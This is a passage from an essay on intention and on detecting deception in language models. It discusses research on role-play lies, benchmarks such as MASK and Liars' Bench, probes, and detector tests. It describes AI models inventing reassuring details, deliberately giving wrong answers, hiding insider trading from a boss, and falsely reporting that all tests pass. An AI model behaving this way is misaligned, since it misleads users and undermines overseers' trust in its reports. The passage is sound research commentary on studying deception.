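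Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014) had already argued in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain* that neuroscientists were looking for the wrong thing. The prefrontal activity that controls action changes continually and depends on what the person sees and does, whereas we think of an intention to eat an apple as one distinct state that is the same whatever the apple looks like and wherever we are. They also note that studies have located intentions in very different parts of the brain, including a region involved in speech when the intention was to speak.

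Kalis accepts this evidence but doesn't conclude that intentions are unreal. Kalis thinks the idea of an intention as a distinct inner cause comes more from philosophers and psychologists than from ordinary speakers. When we say what someone intends, we are saying what they are committed to doing and recognising a pattern that extends over time and beyond the brain. Ryle similarly observed that nobody reports performing five quick acts of will between midday and lunch.

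Some of the evidence from language is doubtful. Kalis, following another philosopher, claims that we don't say a man intended from five until eight to go to a party and then changed his mind. But people do say they meant to go until they heard who else was coming. Still, Kalis's view fits the bombers well, because we can describe every difference between them without mentioning any particular part of their brains. It explains less well why Terror Bomber's adjustments all serve the same plan. Something in him has to keep track of the plan, even if that something takes a different form from one day to the next.

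### Stick insects and poker players

The bombers matter for artificial systems because deception depends on the same distinction. Someone who says something false may foresee that others will believe it, or may say it *in order that* they will. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring something about. They adapt a scale that researchers devised for animals:

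- **Passive deception.** A stick insect looks like a stick and can't stop doing so.
- **Conditioned deception.** An opossum plays dead when something threatens it, and the dog that whines at the door may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably belongs here too, because it seems to be producing a trained response and not trying to make Alice believe anything.
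- **Tactical deception.** A poker player bluffs because she thinks her opponent will believe that she has a good hand and fold.

As with the bombers, we can tell these cases apart by changing the facts, but here the important facts are about what someone else knows or believes. If the poker player learns that her opponent has seen her cards, she has no reason to bluff. The opossum would presumably play dead whatever the predator had concluded. If the model had learned only a reflex, it would still give Alice wrong answers even if she said she already knew the right ones.

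Such tests require some idea of what the system believes and wants. As we saw, we can usually infer any one of belief, desire and action from the other two, but with a language model we often have only the action. Suppose a chatbot tells Mara's neighbour that the shop shuts at eight. Perhaps it believes this and wants to help. Perhaps it believes the shop shuts at six and wants him to miss it. Perhaps it believes the shop shuts at six but thinks it is writing dialogue for a character who has got the time wrong. The chatbot says the same words in all three cases, but it is trying to deceive him only in the second.

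### Playing a liar

Role-play is a practical problem because researchers often use it to produce examples of deception. Chatbots are usually trained to be honest, so the easiest way to get one to deceive is to put it in a story. In one scenario that Smith and colleagues discuss, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. Smith and colleagues think it was writing fiction, and a novelist can write a character who lies without trying to fool the reader.

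Smith and colleagues looked for further evidence by asking models whether they would expect to meet such instructions in real use. Larger and newer models mostly found them implausible, and much less plausible than instructions that real users had written. When asked what job the instructions' author probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher. But the researchers acknowledge that a model that recognises a scenario as fictional when asked may not have been treating it as fictional before.

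In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and Gemini then said that it was Qwen. This would be a lie if Gemini still believed it was Gemini. It kept making the claim even when the researchers said it could stop role-playing, and usually gave it up only after they pressed it hard with evidence. When they had instead told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped claiming to be Qwen at once. The researchers conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself, so its answer was false but honest.

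The comparison doesn't fully rule out simple obedience. A model told to pretend to be Qwen could obey a later instruction to stop pretending, but a model told it *was* Qwen had no pretence to stop, so it could carry on as Qwen and still obey both instructions. The need for evidence is a better sign of belief, because evidence should change a believer's mind.

### A test without an answer key

Smith and colleagues argue that we can't show a deception detector works without examples where we already know what the model intended. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 replies as deceptive, but in 60 of them the model is only playing a part. A perfect detector of deceptive intentions would flag only the other 40 and seem to miss most of the deception. A detector that only recognised dramatic situations might flag 90 and look much better.

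Haynes and colleagues could use button presses as labels because the people in the scanner had no reason to hide what they had chosen, whereas someone who is deceiving us does. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to mislead someone, and Smith and colleagues accept that this is usually clear evidence of such a plan. But if researchers took all their labels from such cases, they would label a model honest whenever it planned to deceive without writing the plan down, and their detector might learn only to recognise talk of deception. Fine-tuning a model to hold a known false belief doesn't provide the missing labels either, because researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief.

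Existing benchmarks were often built for a more modest purpose. MASK, which Richard Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how readily models lie under pressure. It checks whether a reply contradicts one statement that the model is supposed to accept. In one scenario, a church has a rodent problem and a visitor asks whether the staff know about it. A model admitted that they did, but made up reassuring details, saying that the rodents kept well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control firm was dealing with them. MASK counted the reply as honest because the model had told the truth about the one statement being checked. Smith and colleagues found that MASK's labels often disagreed with those of another model that read the whole exchange. They think this matters less for MASK's original purpose, because a model that lies more often than another will probably still get a worse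 score.

Liars' Bench, by Kieran Kretschmar and colleagues, is a test for lie detectors that varies both what the lie is about and the reason for telling it. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model wants to mislead anyone, so identifying a lie requires identifying a belief but not an intention. In one test from an early version, a user asked for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help to build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. It had said something false on purpose, but a model that was trying to deceive the user would hardly have added the explanation. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made this test less heavy-handed.

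Probes can do well on examples like these, but their accuracy can depend heavily on the kind of lie. The methods Cooney and colleagues tested were much less accurate on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. Several teams have also tried their detectors on a scenario in which a model, playing a trading bot called Alpha, can trade on inside information and then has to report to its boss. If the model hides what it knew, it deceives the boss within the story, but it may not think there is a real boss to deceive.

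A defender of probes can reply that detectors trained on simple or fictional lies might also work on serious ones, just as researchers can often steer a model's behaviour with a direction taken from a single pair of prompts. An actor playing a liar and a real liar both have to keep track of what is true and what the other person believes. If models use the same machinery for fictional and real lies, a probe that finds it in one case should find it in the other. Smith and colleagues object only that nobody can yet check whether such a probe works, which a company would want to know before it withdrew a model because of a detector's warning.

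One suggested way to learn something about a deception detector without labelling individual lies is to have two equally good players compete at a game that rewards deception. Each should win about half the time. If one of them gets the detector and then wins 60 games in 100 over a long series, the detector is giving that player useful information. But in Werewolf, a detector could help by recognising who had been given the werewolf's part rather than by detecting deception, so it would also have to work in other games.

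Smith and colleagues are also hopeful about studying models that carry out real tasks, because these models do more than talk. Suppose a programming agent reports that its code passes every test when one test still fails. The false report could be a slip, a habit of sounding confident, or an attempt to mislead the developer. We could run the task again with the failing test already on the developer's screen. An agent that was trying to mislead the developer should drop the claim or try to explain the failure away, while one that says "all tests pass" by habit would probably say it again. If the agent dropped the claim, we would still have to check that it hadn't just noticed its mistake, for instance by showing the failing test to the agent but not to the developer.
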